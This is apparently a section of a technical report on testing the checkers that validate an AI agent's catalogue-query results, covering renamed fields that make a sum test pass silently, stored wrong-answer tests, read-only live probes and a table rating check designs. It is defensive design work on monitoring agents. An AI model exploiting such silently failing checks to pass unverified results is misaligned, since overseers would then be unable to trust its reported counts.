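A check can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose an update to the catalogue renames the field "total_count" to "total". If the harness skips the sum test when "total_count" is missing, every reply passes. The agent works normally, and the laboratory learns of the problem only when it receives 240 kits.

Level 3 of the E-Gas concept suggests testing the checker regularly with answers it should reject. At the start of each session, the harness could run the sum test on a stored set of wrong counts, 240, 240 and 240, and confirm that the result is withheld. It should also run the test on a correct set, 90, 150 and 240, and confirm that the result is released. Dip and colleagues first tried a smaller judge model that rejected correct replies even when it had seen that they passed the consistency test, and that judge would have passed a test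 with only wrong answers.

Stored replies would not reveal the renamed field, because they still use the old name. To detect the change, the harness has to send a live query with a known answer. It can also send a filter name that does not exist. If the catalogue returns the unfiltered count instead of an error, it ignores unknown filters, and its totals need a further check before the harness uses them. Dip and colleagues found this weakness in 10 of 15 public databases with a similar probe. Such probes should only read data, since a deliberately wrong request to book or delete something could do damage.

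Researchers already test their experimental equipment in this way. Before Kraishan collected any data, a self-test confirmed that every injected fault occurred exactly once and that fault-free runs contained none. Panthi and Abdelfattah had to discard a run of *Outcome Monitors* after an audit found that they had placed the faults imprecisely. Both examples are good reasons to test a production checker too, but neither shows how many broken checkers such a test would catch.

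*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA, a hazard analysis method, to an AI tool that carries out hazard analyses. The analysis covers the tool's validators and the gate that controls what it exports. Designers can use this kind of analysis to find ways a checker might fail, then write a test for each one.

### Requirements, evidence and verdicts

The verdicts in the table are for the misspelled filter. "Inference" means the verdict is inferred from how the check works in vehicles, and the experiments above did not test it on this fault.

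| Design | What it requires | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check on the reply | Normal limits for each field | Learned rules flagged 3.5% of faulted runs and 6.2% of fault-free ones (Dip and colleagues) | Does not catch the fault |
| Schema check on the request | A published list of parameters, ideally with accepted values | Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.0% on real databases (Dip and colleagues) | Catches it, and the agent can usually recover |
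| List of applied filters | A tool that reports which filters it used | Inference | Should catch it at little cost |
| Age of the data | A timestamp and a limit for each task | Inference | Does not catch it, but can catch stale data |
| Parts that sum to a total | Extra queries, complete records and stable data | Caught 60% of wrong counts from new fault types (Dip and colleagues) | Catches it, if the harness withholds the count |
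| Second source | Data or a route that does not share the fault | Repeating the query left 89.5% wrong (Dip and colleagues); benefit of a separate database: inference | Should catch it if the source is independent |
| Limit on the action | A limit calculated without the agent's count | Enforced rules prevented violations (He and colleagues); use against silent faults: inference | Limits the damage but does not correct the count |
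| Known wrong results | Stored cases and safe live queries with known answers | Inference | Tests the checker, not the agent's result |
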